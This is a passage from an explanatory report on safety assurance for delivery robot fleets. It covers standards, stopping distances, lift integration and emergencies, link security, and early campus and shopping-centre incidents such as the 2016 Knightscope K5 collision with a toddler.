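# Safety assurance for robot fleets that travel between floors, buildings and streets

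## The robots, the journey and the basic safety terms

Delivery robots are electric, mostly wheeled machines that carry meals, medicines, linen or parcels with nobody on board. They are a type of service robot, which is a robot that does useful work for people outside industrial production. *New World Robotics Data* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Indoor work away from public traffic was still the most important part of the transport business in 2024, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. But some robots now ride a lift (an elevator), pass through an automatic door and cross a street in one trip. On such a trip, the owner of the ground, the rules and the people nearby change every few minutes. The main safety question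 is whether anyone assures the whole trip or only its parts.

### The machines

The TUG robot is a motorised base that carries carts of linen, medicines or rubbish in hospitals and hotels. Its maker, Aethon, quotes a payload of 1,000 lb (about 450 kg) and a speed of 76 cm per second (2.7 km/h) in *Change Hospitality*. It navigates with laser, ultrasonic and infrared sensors, according to Aethon's *Change Manufacturing*. The people around it are often ill or in a hurry. The American hospital group Mercy tells patients in *TUG Autonomous Mobile Robots* that they will probably see one during their stay.

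Relay, a robot for hotels and hospitals, is much smaller. An article in Communications of the ACM described it as a cylinder three feet tall that takes crisps and toothpaste to guests' rooms. A seller's listing, Robozaps' *Savioke Relay*, gives its weight as 45 kg and its speed as 1 metre per second, and says it has sonar, depth cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Starship runs six-wheeled robots outdoors, on university campuses and pavements (sidewalks). They weigh about 38 kg empty, travel at about 6.4 km/h, and each has twelve cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. An earlier model in the Science Museum Group's collection weighs 25 kg and is 57 cm wide, which could get in the way of a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement. Serve Robotics runs faster pavement robots in American cities. New Atlas reported that its third generation has a top speed of 11 mph (17.7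 km/h).

A draft safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, calls the outdoor class of robot an "autonomous cargo e-transporter", meaning a driverless electric vehicle that delivers goods in public places. The draft, IEC 63281-2-2, *E-transporters* (2025), gives usual speeds as either below 6 km/h, a walking pace, or up to 30 km/h, and adds that some products are faster.

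How badly a robot could hurt someone depends on both its weight and its speed. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) starts from injury epidemiology, the study of how energy passes into the body, whether through a collision, heat, or the battery and wiring. The energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed. An empty Starship robot at full speed carries about 60 joules. A full TUG load carries about 130 joules at less than half that speed, not counting the robot itself. The slower indoor robot can therefore hit a person with more energy, and it works near walls, where it could pin someone.

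### One trip from building A to building B

Suppose a robot collects a meal on the ground floor of building A, leaves through an automatic door, follows a path, crosses a road, enters building B and takes a lift to the fifth floor. The fleet operator, the company that runs the robots from day to day, sent it. Software called the fleet manager chose the route. This software assigns trips to many robots and coordinates their use of paths, doors and lifts. A remote operator, a person who watches, advises or drives robots from elsewhere over a network, may be looking after several robots at once.

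| Stage | Who could be hurt, and how | Who controls the place |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in building A | Kitchen staff at the lid; people in the lobby who trip over a low machine | Owner of building A |
| Automatic door | Someone coming the other way, caught between robot and door | Owner of building A |
| Path | Walkers, children, a blind person with a cane, a cyclist who swerves | Campus or city |
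| Road crossing | Cyclists and drivers who brake late; a wheelchair user whose ramp the robot blocks | City or other road authority |
| Door into building B | People in the entrance; anyone who slips on water from the wheels | Owner of building B |
| Lift | A passenger whom the robot pins or shuts in | Owner of building B, with the lift maintenance firm |
| Fifth-floor corridor | Someone stepping out of an office; the customer bending over the lid | Owner or tenant of building B |

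In every row, the maker is responsible for the robot's design and the fleet operator for sending it there. Neither controls the door, the traffic signal or the lift. "The city" is a simplification, because in the United States permission often comes from the state. A Starship executive interviewed in Pulse 2.0's *Starship* counted 25 states, plus Washington, D.C., with rules that allow delivery robots.

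The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has tried to clarify these roles in ISO 31101, a standard for managing the safety of robot services. Under ISO's *Robotics* (2023), the "application service provider", which here would normally be the fleet operator, plans the service and has overall responsibility for it, including its safety. If the provider hires another company to run the robots, that company must operate them safely for the agreed use, but the provider keeps overall responsibility. The provider must also consider the needs of "field owners", such as the two building owners, and of public authorities.

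In ISO's terms, a passer-by is a "third party", meaning someone in the robot's operating space who neither receives nor works for the service, and who generally knows nothing about that particular robot's safety. Most of the people in the table are third parties, who have not agreed to anything and cannot be trained.

### Risk assessment and the order of remedies

Engineers judge such dangers by a method that ISO wrote for machinery in general. In ISO 12100, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot in motion. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Risk assessment means listing what could hurt people and estimating how badly and how likely, before deciding what to reduce. The designer works in this order:

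1. Set the limits of the machine: its intended use, its foreseeable misuse, its space, its lifetime and the people near it, including children.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations that expose people to them.
3. Estimate the risk of each.
4. Decide whether that risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, then go round again.

The designer repeats this for each hazard under each condition of use, and checks whether the remedy has created a new hazard. For example, a delivery robot that stops for any obstacle protects the person in front of it, but if it stops on a road crossing, it can be left standing in traffic.

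ISO 12100 also warns that few or no accidents do not prove that risk is low, which matters when companies in this field argue that their robots are safe. Starship, for example, reports more than 10 million deliveries and about 125,000 road crossings a day. These figures are some evidence of safety, since a robot that often ran people over would not have reached them, but estimating the risk also requires the number of injuries and near misses over the same distance. ISO 12100 has a gap for robots on the pavement because it excludes harm to property and domestic animals, such as a dog on a lead. ISO 31101 defines harm more broadly and includes property and the environment.

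Once a risk needs reducing, ISO 12100 sets the order of remedies, known as the three-step method. Safer design comes first, such as a lighter robot, a lower top speed or no gaps that can trap a finger. Safeguards come second, such as sensors that detect a person and stop the wheels. Information for users comes last and covers warning signs, signals and instructions. An earlier edition, whose content ISO carried over without technical change, explains the order. Protection built into the machine tends to last, but even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions (ISO, 2003).

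On a pavement the third step is weaker still, because instructions can reach the kitchen staff and the remote operator but not a child on the path. Lights, flags and sounds help only if people notice them and guess their meaning. The first two steps therefore have to provide nearly all the protection for third parties. ISO is revising the standard. The first draft, *Safety of machinery* (2024), added cybersecurity and the changing behaviour of artificial intelligence to what designers must consider. A further draft was open for public comment until September 2026, according to the German standards body's notice.

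### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Stopping for a person and limiting speed are safety functions, but finding the shortest route usually is not. A safety function is only as reliable as the parts that carry it out, so another ISO standard, 13849-1, grades its reliability by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The component maker IDEC explains that the levels are based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. According to the table in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, level a means an average of one dangerous failure every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, and level d means one every 1 million to 10 million hours.

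Designers choose the level by asking how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm, according to SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*. The answers vary along the example trip. For instance, a passenger in the corner of a lift cannot step aside the way an alert adult in a wide lobby can.

The number of failures also grows with the size of the fleet. A thousand robots that each run ten hours a day accumulate 3.65 million hours a year. At level d, a single safety function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between about once every three years and almost four times a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can only hurt someone who is in the way at that moment.

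A high performance level also does not prevent the robot's software from mistaking a crouching child for a bag, which can happen even when every component is working as designed. The IEC draft covers hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions in a separate clause.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

For the commonest safety function, stopping, there is a simple formula:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

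Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time in seconds and a the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the distance covered while braking. With illustrative values of t = 0.3 s and a = 2 m/s², a robot travelling at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) covers 0.5 m before braking and 0.7 m while braking, about 1.2 m in all. At 15 km/h (4.17 m/s) it covers 1.25 m before braking and 4.3 m while braking, about 5.6 m in all. Making the robot two and a half times as fast makes its stopping distance nearly five times as long, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

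The other values matter as well. Each row below changes one thing and keeps the rest.

| Condition | At 6 km/h | At 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.2 m | 5.6 m |
| Reaction time of 1 s | 2.4 m | 8.5 m |
| Downhill slope of 5% | 1.4 m | 7.0 m |
| Load adds a quarter to the mass, same braking force | 1.4 m | 6.7 m |
| Ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1 | 1.9 m | 10.1 m |
| Harder braking, at half of gravity (4.9 m/s²) | 0.8 m | 3.0 m |

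Reaction time includes sensing, computing and the delay before the brakes engage. If the stop depends on a remote operator, it also includes the operator's reaction time and the network delay. Streeter reports that people take up to one second to react when attentive and up to two when distracted, and that Serve designed its robot to react faster. On a downhill slope, gravity counteracts part of the braking. A load makes the robot slow down less quickly if the motors or brakes limit the braking force, and a load that sits high can also tip the robot over.

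A robot's deceleration cannot exceed the friction coefficient times gravity, so wet ground, leaves or ice limit how hard it can brake, however good its brakes are. Streeter gives the braking of Serve's robots as roughly half of gravity, similar to that of pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Braking that hard requires a friction coefficient of at least about 0.5, which dry paving provides but an icy pavement in Chicago, one of Serve's cities, does not.

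The formula also assumes that the other person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers another 3.3 m while it stops from 15 km/h in the base case, so the robot needs to detect that person almost 9 m away. It cannot do this at a blind corner or a doorway, so it has to approach them slowly.

### Where a robot may run, and what happens when it cannot

Because of these limits, makers define an operational design domain, which is the places, surfaces, weather, speeds and traffic for which they designed the robot. The idea comes from automated road vehicles, for which ISO (2023) specified how to describe such a domain. A domain for the example trip would have to cover a polished lobby, a wet path, a crossing and a lift. A change in the weather, such as snow, can put a robot outside its domain even if the robot has not moved.

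The fallback is what the robot and its operator do when the planned trip cannot safely continue. It often begins with a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by a detected danger or fault, from which the robot can later resume. An emergency stop instead starts with a single human action, such as pressing a button. According to Streeter, when a Serve robot cannot get through, it alerts a remote supervisor, who guides it. IEC's draft likewise allows an authorised person to drive the robot remotely when conditions go beyond its domain. The remote driver then handles the hardest situations with the slowest reaction time in the table above, so the robot's own ability to stop still matters while a person is driving.

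### A safe product and a safe service

Certifying a product means checking a type of robot against a standard. The certificate covers only what the standard covers, and buyers can easily misread it. IEC's *E-Transporters* (2024), for example, contains tests of how well cargo robots move but no safety requirements. Buyers may think it covers the safety of the whole trip because it applies to robots in hotels, offices, hospitals and on public roads.

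An argument that a service is safe has to cover much more: this robot, on this route, with these doors, staff and remote operators. ISO separates product safety from service safety and warns that ISO 31101 is not a product safety standard. It asks makers to pass on the risks that remain after design, and service providers to report back what happens in use. One way to present the argument is as a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. If the customer on the fifth floor moves to a building with an older lift, the robot's certificate does not change, but the fleet operator has to redo the part of the argument that depends on the building.

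## Riding lifts: from human help to connected lifts

A wheeled robot without arms cannot press a lift button. To travel between floors, it needs a person to press the button, an arm, or a lift that accepts commands from a computer. Early office robots relied on people, and some laboratories still work on arms that can press buttons, but large lift makers now offer lifts that robots can connect to directly.

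### Robots without a link to the lift

A hospital delivery robot with no link to the lift cannot get past the lift lobby on its own. A porter or nurse has to call the lift, make sure the robot gets in and choose its floor. Hospital staff can learn that routine, but a robot in an ordinary office building has to rely on whoever walks past.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Manuela Veloso and colleagues built the CoBots, which asked passers-by to press lift buttons and open doors. They called this "symbiotic autonomy", meaning that the robot's software keeps track of what the robot cannot do and asks for help with it. In *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, a 2025 study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Arlt, Reister and colleagues point out that the robot was stranded when nobody came. The CoBot researchers recorded long waits, which they reduced by sending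 the robot to look for helpers and by studying whom it should ask.

Human help had a safety benefit because the person who pressed the lift button could see whether the robot had room. A connected lift works without that person, so sensors and signals have to provide the check.

The KIT team worked with ARMAR-7, a humanoid household robot that has hands and can press buttons. Its software first tries to ride alone and requests help only when people are in the way. To decide where the robot should stand, it gives each possible position a cost:

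c = cₙ + cₘ + cₚ + cₛ

Here cₙ rises with the distance to travel and the closeness of obstacles, cₘ with the difficulty of reaching the button, and cₛ with closeness to people. The term cₚ limits the robot to positions where its camera has a good view of the button. The software rules out any position inside someone's personal space. If people stand too close to the button, the robot asks the nearest person to move aside or press the button.

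In simulation, Arlt and colleagues compared this method with a robot that never asked for help and a CoBot-style robot that always did. They ran each robot 20 times in each of seven situations.

| Situation at the lift | Never asks | Always asks | KIT's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody there | 95% | 0% | 90% |
| Someone blocking the outside buttons | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| A bystander near the lift | 90% | 95% | 100% |
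| Someone waiting, lift already called | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Someone leaving the lift | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| A passenger who stays inside | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Three people: one leaving, one boarding, one at the buttons | 0% | 85% | 55% |

KIT's method had an average success rate of 91%, against 65% for the robot that always asked and just under 48% for the one that never did. One run changes a result by five percentage points, so small differences mean little. The last row matters more because it is closest to an office lift at nine in the morning. In that row, the robot that always asked succeeded in 17 of 20 runs and KIT's in only 11.

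The simulation also made the task easier for all three robots. People cooperated whenever they could, and the doors closed only after the robot had passed through, so they could never close on it. With the real ARMAR-7, the researchers held the doors open by hand because the robot had no safe way of entering. It usually cleared the doorway within six seconds of the doors opening, but sometimes took much longer. It pressed the button successfully in about half of its attempts and could not tell whether the press had worked. When someone wanted to get out, it sometimes backed away late. The study is good evidence that a robot should be able to ask for help, but not that such a robot can ride safely without a researcher at the door.

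### Connecting the lift

A robot that calls a lift over a network does not need to find or press a button. *Communication between collaborative mobile industrial robots and elevators* (Välikylä, 2022) describes three common ways to connect the two. The first adds an input/output card beside the lift's controls to translate network messages into electrical signals. The second adds a programmable logic controller (PLC) there instead, a small industrial computer that can translate the messages and also carry out simple logic. The third uses an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send commands directly to the lift. Newer lifts usually have an API or can easily get one.

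Otis, the American lift maker, started work on its own robot interface in about 2018, after seeing robots spread in China. Nick Cope of Otis says in *Otis shares the secrets to controlling elevators for robots* (Oitzman, 2025) that the company already had ways to read and control its lifts and wanted to offer them through the cloud. The older method wired one robot to one lift, whereas the cloud service can connect several robots to a whole group of lifts. It works with most Otis equipment from the past 30 years. By late 2025, Otis had dealt with more than 60 robot companies. But the interface works only with Otis lifts, so a fleet that serves two buildings may need two connections.

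Open-RMF, a free software framework for coordinating robots of different makes, translates between robots and lifts. According to OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)*, a driver program for the lift publishes its state and receives requests. A second program, the adapter, supervises those requests by comparing the lift's current state with the desired one. Changi General Hospital in Singapore describes a related system, RoMi-H, which also connects robots to card access, fire safety and nurse call systems.

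*Lift and Doors Integration* describes in detail one Open-RMF installation, in a library with a service lift and automatic doors on five floors. The lift company added a robot mode, called "AGV mode" after automated guided vehicles. A server passes Open-RMF's requests to a PLC beside the lift. The PLC opens and closes electrical contacts, and the lift's own controls respond to them.

Translation can fail over small details. *RMF does not send a command to board the lift*, a post by MrOCW on an Open-RMF forum, describes a robot that never received the command to board. The request named the floor "L03", but the lift reported "L3". The post does not confirm that this mismatch was the cause. A status message dated five and a half minutes after the request shows the lift open and assigned to the robot. Nobody was in danger, but other people could not easily have used the lift.

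Singapore responded to such problems with a common set of messages. Singapore Standards' *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (2021), or TR 93, defined the minimum data that robots, lifts and doors should exchange, and the hardware they need. According to the property company CapitaLand (2022), TR 93 guided trials with Changi General Hospital and the lift maker KONE. In 2025, Singapore Standards replaced it with a full standard under the same title, SS 713, whose scope includes safety considerations, fire evacuation and power failure.

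ISO has begun work on an international counterpart, *Robotics — Infrastructure for robot applications* (26159-2), a planned standard for how robots connect to lifts and automatic doors. Its description repeats much of the Singapore wording. The project was still at an early stage in mid-2026. The standard will set the minimum data to exchange but not a specific message protocol, so two products could both meet it and still need a translator between them.

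### A lift for the robot alone, or a shared one

The library reserves the lift for the robot during each ride. When Open-RMF requests robot mode, the lift first takes the passengers inside to the floors they have already chosen, so that they can get out. It cancels calls from the landings and then ignores the buttons. Displays and a loudspeaker announce that the lift is in automatic transport operation.

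Reserving the lift for the robot follows the first step in ISO's order of remedies, because it removes the hazardous situation instead of guarding against it. With no passengers in the lift, nobody can end up between the robot and the wall. However, people wait longer for the lift. If a robot ride takes two minutes, ten rides an hour keep people out of the lift for a third of the time. That may be acceptable in a building with a separate service lift, but probably not in one with a single passenger lift, especially if someone there uses a wheelchair and has no other way up.

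A reserved lift may also still have someone inside. Välikylä connected a MiR200 transport robot to two KONE goods lifts at a GE Healthcare factory in Helsinki. After the robot's system reserves a lift, it waits until the lift has stood still with its doors closed for a set time, which it treats as a sign that nobody is inside. The buttons inside the lift keep working in case someone is. This is a sensible precaution, but a child who has pressed nothing or a person who has collapsed produces the same signals as an empty lift, so the robot still has to check with its own sensors when the doors open.

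Otis takes the other approach and treats robots as occupants of the building who ride with everyone else. People then lose less time, but they share a small closed space with the machine. Arlt and colleagues note that a robot keeping even a normal personal distance of 0.5 to 1 metre could not board most occupied lifts, although it would fit. Designers therefore have to choose between a robot that rarely gets a ride and one that stands closer to strangers than a polite person would. In the second case, the robot should at least stand still throughout the ride.

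The case where people and robots share a building is also the less settled of the two. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Promotion of Standard Specification Establishment and Service Commercialization*, Hyundai Elevator and Kakao Mobility agreed in August 2024 to develop standards for connecting robots to lifts in ordinary shared buildings.

### One ride, step by step

A ride begins when the robot drives to a waiting point on its map and the fleet manager requests the lift. The hazard at this stage is to people the robot cannot detect, such as passengers already riding the lift or a mechanic working in the shaft. The library's lift protects passengers by completing their trips before it responds to the robot. In Helsinki, the lift signals when it is under inspection or out of order, and the robot does not try to use it.

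A robot waiting for a lift must stand to one side of the doors, out of the way of people coming out. In the KIT simulation, the robot that did not let passengers out first succeeded in only 15% of the runs in which someone was leaving, because it and the passenger blocked each other. In a real lobby, the passenger would probably squeeze past and could trip over a low robot. The wait also needs a time limit. The library's controller gives up if the lift has not switched to robot mode within ten minutes.

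Once the doors open, the robot has to check for space. Its lidar must tell a clear floor from one with feet, a pushchair or a suitcase on it, and the mirrors and polished metal in many lifts reflect the laser light and cause false readings. Weight also matters, because a full TUG load of about 450 kg equals six passengers of 75 kg each, not counting the robot itself. Lifts can signal that they are overloaded, and *Requirements for SAREF4LIFT*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes that signal in its list of lift data. But the signal comes only after the robot has boarded, and the robot then has to reverse out past anyone who followed it in. It is better for the fleet manager to have the robot's weight beforehand and for the robot to wait for another lift if the first is busy.

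Lift doors can close on a robot as it boards. The usual safeguard is a command that holds them open until the robot is inside, but the robot also needs to detect the doors itself, because the library's server publishes the lift's state only every two seconds. In that time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel 2 metres, which is enough to take it from the landing into the lift.

Earlier lidar methods could mistake a person in the doorway for a closed door. Software by Arlt and colleagues divides the doorway into small boxes and marks each one as free, occupied or hidden. Their lift's two door panels move symmetrically, so the software can work out where a hidden panel is from the visible one. An obstacle with free space on both sides cannot be part of a door, so the software ignores it when estimating how far the doors are open. The method still needs a clear view near the middle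 of the doorway.

The sill, where the floor of the building meets the floor of the lift, has a narrow gap and often a small step. A small wheel can catch there, and a tall load can tip. A robot stuck on the sill keeps the doors from closing, which takes the lift out of service. The remedies are mostly mechanical, such as larger wheels, a lower load and an approach at a right angle to the gap.

If boarding fails, the software decides what to do based on the robot's reported position. In *Preventing rotation in lift and use docking to enter and exit*, an exchange among Open-RMF developers, cwrx777 describes the logic. If the robot is inside the lift, Open-RMF sends the lift to the destination. If it is outside, Open-RMF releases the lift, moves the robot back and calls the lift again. The reported position has to be accurate to within a few centimetres, because otherwise a robot that is half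 inside would count as having boarded. The lift's door sensors are the next safeguard.

The radio link often fails when the doors close, because a metal lift car blocks Wi-Fi. Välikylä measured a drop from about −55 to −80 dBm, which leaves about one three-hundredth of the signal's power and is below the −75 dBm the robot needs. Without the link, the robot cannot send its floor call or learn where it is. He planned to put a Wi-Fi access point inside each lift, connected by cable through the shaft, but could not get the parts in time. Moving an access point close to the shaft kept the signal just strong enough for his tests.

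Before leaving the lift, the robot must confirm which floor it is on. Many floors of an office building look alike in lidar scans, and a robot that loads the wrong map may head for a stairwell where the map shows a corridor. In Helsinki, the robot relies on floor signals from the lift. An independent check would be safer, and some earlier research robots used a pressure sensor. Air pressure falls by about 12 pascals per metre of height, or roughly 35 pascals for a 3-metre storey. Weather can change the pressure by far more than that over a day, but not usually during a one-minute ride, so the robot can use the pressure change since it boarded to work out how many storeys it has travelled.

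People waiting on the landing may block the robot's way out. A reserved lift handles this well, and the library's lift stays at the floor with its doors open until it receives another command. In a shared lift, the doors will try to close, and the robot may be carried to a floor not on its route. The robot has to announce that it is getting out, wait, and accept missing its floor instead of pushing forward.

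The last step is to release the lift. Without time limits or a manual override, a robot that breaks down just outside the doors or a fleet manager that crashes could keep everyone else from using the lift. The library has both safeguards, and its staff can turn a key to take the lift back at any moment.

Välikylä tested the whole sequence in two lifts. In one, the robot could not complete any rides because an update to the lift's access control system had introduced a fault that let through only one floor call each time the system started. Only technicians approved by KONE could fix it, and none was available soon enough. In the other, the robot completed seven of ten rides, and the lift never came for the other three. None of the failures was dangerous, since the robot was left waiting in a corridor. But seven successful boardings are too few to show how reliably the robot handles doors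 and sills, as they are statistically compatible with a true boarding failure rate of up to about one in three.

### Fire, medical emergencies and power failure

The library's document lists what happens to the lift when something goes wrong.

| Event | What the lift system does | How robot rides resume |
|---|---|---|
| Server loses contact with the PLC | Returns the lift to passengers | Automatically, when contact returns |
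| Fire alarm | Ends robot mode, sends the lift to the first floor, keeps the doors open and switches on a warning beacon | Staff restart the PLC |
| Lift out of operation | Ends robot mode | Automatically, when the lift works again |
| Lift fails to reach its floor within two minutes | Returns the lift to passengers | Staff restart the PLC |
| Staff turn the key to manual | Returns the lift to passengers | Staff turn the key back |

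These are sound rules for a lift, because in every case people get it back. But the table does not cover a robot that is inside the lift at the time. If the server loses contact during a ride, the next passenger may find a motionless robot in the lift, which is mainly a nuisance. The greater danger is that when contact returns, the robot will resume its trip among people who have since stepped in. The robot should check its surroundings again before it moves, as it would after any protective stop.

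Fire is the hardest case. In *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics, a developer of Open-RMF, told Robotics 24/7 that robots need to move to the sides of hallways when an alarm sounds. According to *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook*, one of the library project's acceptance tests required a robot to park in a designated safe spot during a fire alarm. The lift's control box also has a button that simulates an alarm, so the team could test the lift's response without setting off a real one.

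A robot inside the lift has nowhere safe to go. In Helsinki, the robot is designed to give up all control of the lift and remain passive. The building's fire system then controls where the lift goes, which in the library would be the first floor, with the doors open. Firefighters may need the lift while the robot is still in it. They could push out a 45 kg hotel robot if its wheels turn freely, but a loaded hospital cart may be too heavy. Alternatively, the robot could drive slowly out into the lobby, where people are leaving the building, and park against a wall that the building owner has chosen beforehand. That seems better than blocking the lift, provided that the robot can still locate itself and somebody has tested the manoeuvre.

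Medical emergencies raise a similar conflict, because a hospital bed takes up most of a lift's floor. Otis's interface can notify a robot's software when a medical team has taken over a lift or the lift is in fire service, so that the robot can react. But Cope told Oitzman that Otis encourages robot companies to consider implementing these emergency sequences, which is weaker than requiring them. A fleet operator could therefore have a working connection to the lift but no programmed response to its most important messages. A hospital can close this gap by requiring in its contract that the operator demonstrate the response before any robot rides.

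If a power failure stops the lift, a robot inside keeps running on its own battery. It can wait if it is alone, but if people are in the lift with it, it should stay still and keep its lights on, because there may be no other light. It may also lose its radio link, because the building's Wi-Fi needs power too. The fleet operator then has to learn from the lift company or the building's staff that a robot is stuck in the lift. Somebody also has to make sure that the robot does not drive off unexpectedly when a rescuer opens the doors.

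ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (ISO 8100-1, second edition, 2026) is the main international standard for building and installing new lifts. It specifies no additional requirements for lifts that firefighters use or that help to evacuate people with disabilities. It also does not specify how a lift behaves when it receives a recall signal in a fire, which a separate standard, EN 81-73, covers in Europe. ISO 8100-1 does not apply to lifts installed before its publication in March 2026, which include almost every lift that robots ride today. The fleet operator therefore has to find out what each lift does in a fire.

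### Testing the robot for the lift

South Korea has gone further than most countries in testing robots specifically for lifts. Elevator World's *South Korea Sets Standards For Delivery Robot Elevator Use* reported a government plan for two national standards on indoor delivery and the safe use of lifts, covering speed control, protective braking, height differences and falls. Robots that can ride lifts are commercially attractive because they can serve a whole tower. The Asia Business Daily's *Can You Ride the Elevator?* reported that Woowa Brothers, which runs South Korea's largest food delivery app, had made 5,000 robot deliveries in Seoul's Trade Tower by March 2024.

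South Korea's government also revised its lift safety standards. The revised standards took effect on 2 March 2022 and set safety criteria for wireless devices in lifts that robots ride (Delivery Robot ICT Convergence Standard Framework Development Committee, 2023). But in December 2023 the committee, a group of officials, researchers and companies, noted that there was still no certification scheme for the links between delivery robots and lifts or traffic lights.

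The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA) assesses the robots. In March 2024 an indoor delivery robot from a subsidiary of Gaon Group passed KIRIA's lift-boarding evaluation, which consisted of a document review and on-site checks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gaon Group's 'AI Service Robot' Roams Daily Life*. The evaluation covered obstacle detection, crossing steps and gaps, protective stops and control of the lift. A cleaning robot and a delivery robot passed in June 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *VD Company* identified the standard behind the assessment as KS B 7317. By then the assessment also covered tipping, falling and battery safety.

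These criteria match the hazards of boarding well, and a building owner has good reason to prefer a robot that has passed. But a pass does not show that the robot will work safely with the building's own lift. The fault in Helsinki arose in the lift's access control after an update, and no earlier assessment of the robot would have found it. Someone has to test the robot and lift together, and repeat the test when either changes.

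ISO is adding lifts to ISO 13482, its safety standard for service robots. The foreword to *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, lists robots that work with lifts among the main additions. The new clause 6.11, "Interworking with a lift (an elevator)", is in the chapter on safety-related control systems, alongside stopping, speed control and obstacle sensing. The draft therefore treats the connection to the lift as a safety matter. It also lists ISO/TS 8100-21, a technical specification on lift safety, as a normative reference, which means that users need it to apply the standard.

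The clause takes up less than a page, since the contents list that accompanies ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows the next clause starting on the same page. Annex H, "Example of safety evaluation methods for lift boarding robots", runs to two pages at most. The annex is informative, which in ISO's usage means that it offers guidance and sets no requirements, so a maker could follow the standard and evaluate lift boarding by some other method. ISO listed the final draft as in the approval phase in June 2026.

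The draft's requirements apply to the robot's maker and supplier, while ISO 8100-1 addresses the lift and ISO 26159-2 will address the connection between robot and lift. Together they could cover most of the ride. But a robot can meet the draft's requirements, and a lift can meet ISO 8100-1, without anyone having tested a fire alarm while that robot was between floors. The owner of building B and the fleet operator would have to arrange that test together.

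### Protecting the link

Connecting a lift to a network also exposes it to attack. Välikylä notes that an isolated lift needs little more protection than a locked control room, because an intruder has to reach the controls in person. Once the lift is on a network, malware can send it false commands or keep it from working. An attacker can also intercept and change genuine messages.

In 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed serious flaws in the software that manages Aethon's TUG hospital robots. An attacker who reached the server over the network could have taken control of robots without logging in, and could also have interfered with the lifts and automatic doors they use. Aethon issued fixes. The flaws were in the fleet manager's server, not in the lifts, but a lift that accepts commands from a fleet manager is exposed to that system's weaknesses.

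The first defence is to verify who is sending each command, and the second is to limit what the link can do. In the library, the PLC can switch only a few electrical contacts, each with a fixed meaning, and cannot send the lift to the basement. Someone who broke into the server could call the lift, hold its doors open or keep it in robot mode. Turning the manual key would end this, because the controller then ignores requests for robot mode.

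The right level of protection depends on who needs the lift. The library project's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* rated the impact of an incident there as trivial, partly because the system held no sensitive data. In a hospital, a few minutes without a lift could delay a patient on the way to surgery.

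## The first robots on campuses and pavements, 2016 to 2023

Staff in a hospital or hotel can learn how a robot behaves and warn the people around it. From the mid-2010s, companies also ran robots among people nobody had warned, first on patrol in shopping centres and then on deliveries across university campuses and along pavements. The best-documented incidents of those years involved a toddler, a wheelchair user and a 73-year-old parking attendant. All three were third parties in ISO's sense, because none was a customer or worked with the robots.

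### A toddler in a shopping centre

In 2015, the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, introduced the K5, a security robot made by Knightscope. It is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs 300 lb (136 kg) and patrols at about 1 mph (1.6 km/h). In July 2016, a K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy. According to his mother, the robot hit his head, he fell face down, and it kept moving forward and ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*).

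Knightscope (2016) gave a different account in its incident report. The boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front corner and fell, and the robot stopped. It resumed its patrol once his family had picked him up. His mother told reporters that this account was untrue and that she had tried to push the robot back, according to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*.

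The dispute is partly about what the sensors recorded. Knightscope noted that they registered no vibration and that the motors did not fault, which they would have done on meeting an obstacle. The company treated this as evidence that the robot had not run over anyone. But a toddler's foot may be too small and soft to set off either signal in a 136 kg machine. In that case, the missing alert would mean that the robot could not detect a child under its wheels, which is worse. In *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016), the Stanford Daily took the report as an admission that the sensors had missed an obstacle. Driving a K5 over a dummy foot would have helped settle the question.

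At 1 mph, a K5 has only about 14 joules of kinetic energy, less than a quarter that of an empty Starship robot at full speed. The main danger was that a heavy machine can injure a small child at any speed if it keeps pushing or rests a wheel on the child's foot.

Knightscope also said that its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without any other reported incident. The boy's mother said a guard had told her that a robot had hurt another child a few days earlier. If that is true, Knightscope's record was clean only because nobody had reported the injury. Starship's early figures were also weak evidence of safety. Farber wrote that its delivery robots had covered 5,000 miles and met more than 400,000 people with no reported accidents. Even if every accident was reported, having none in 5,000 miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 1,700 miles, so the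 figures could not show that Starship's robots were safer than the K5.

### Deliveries on campus

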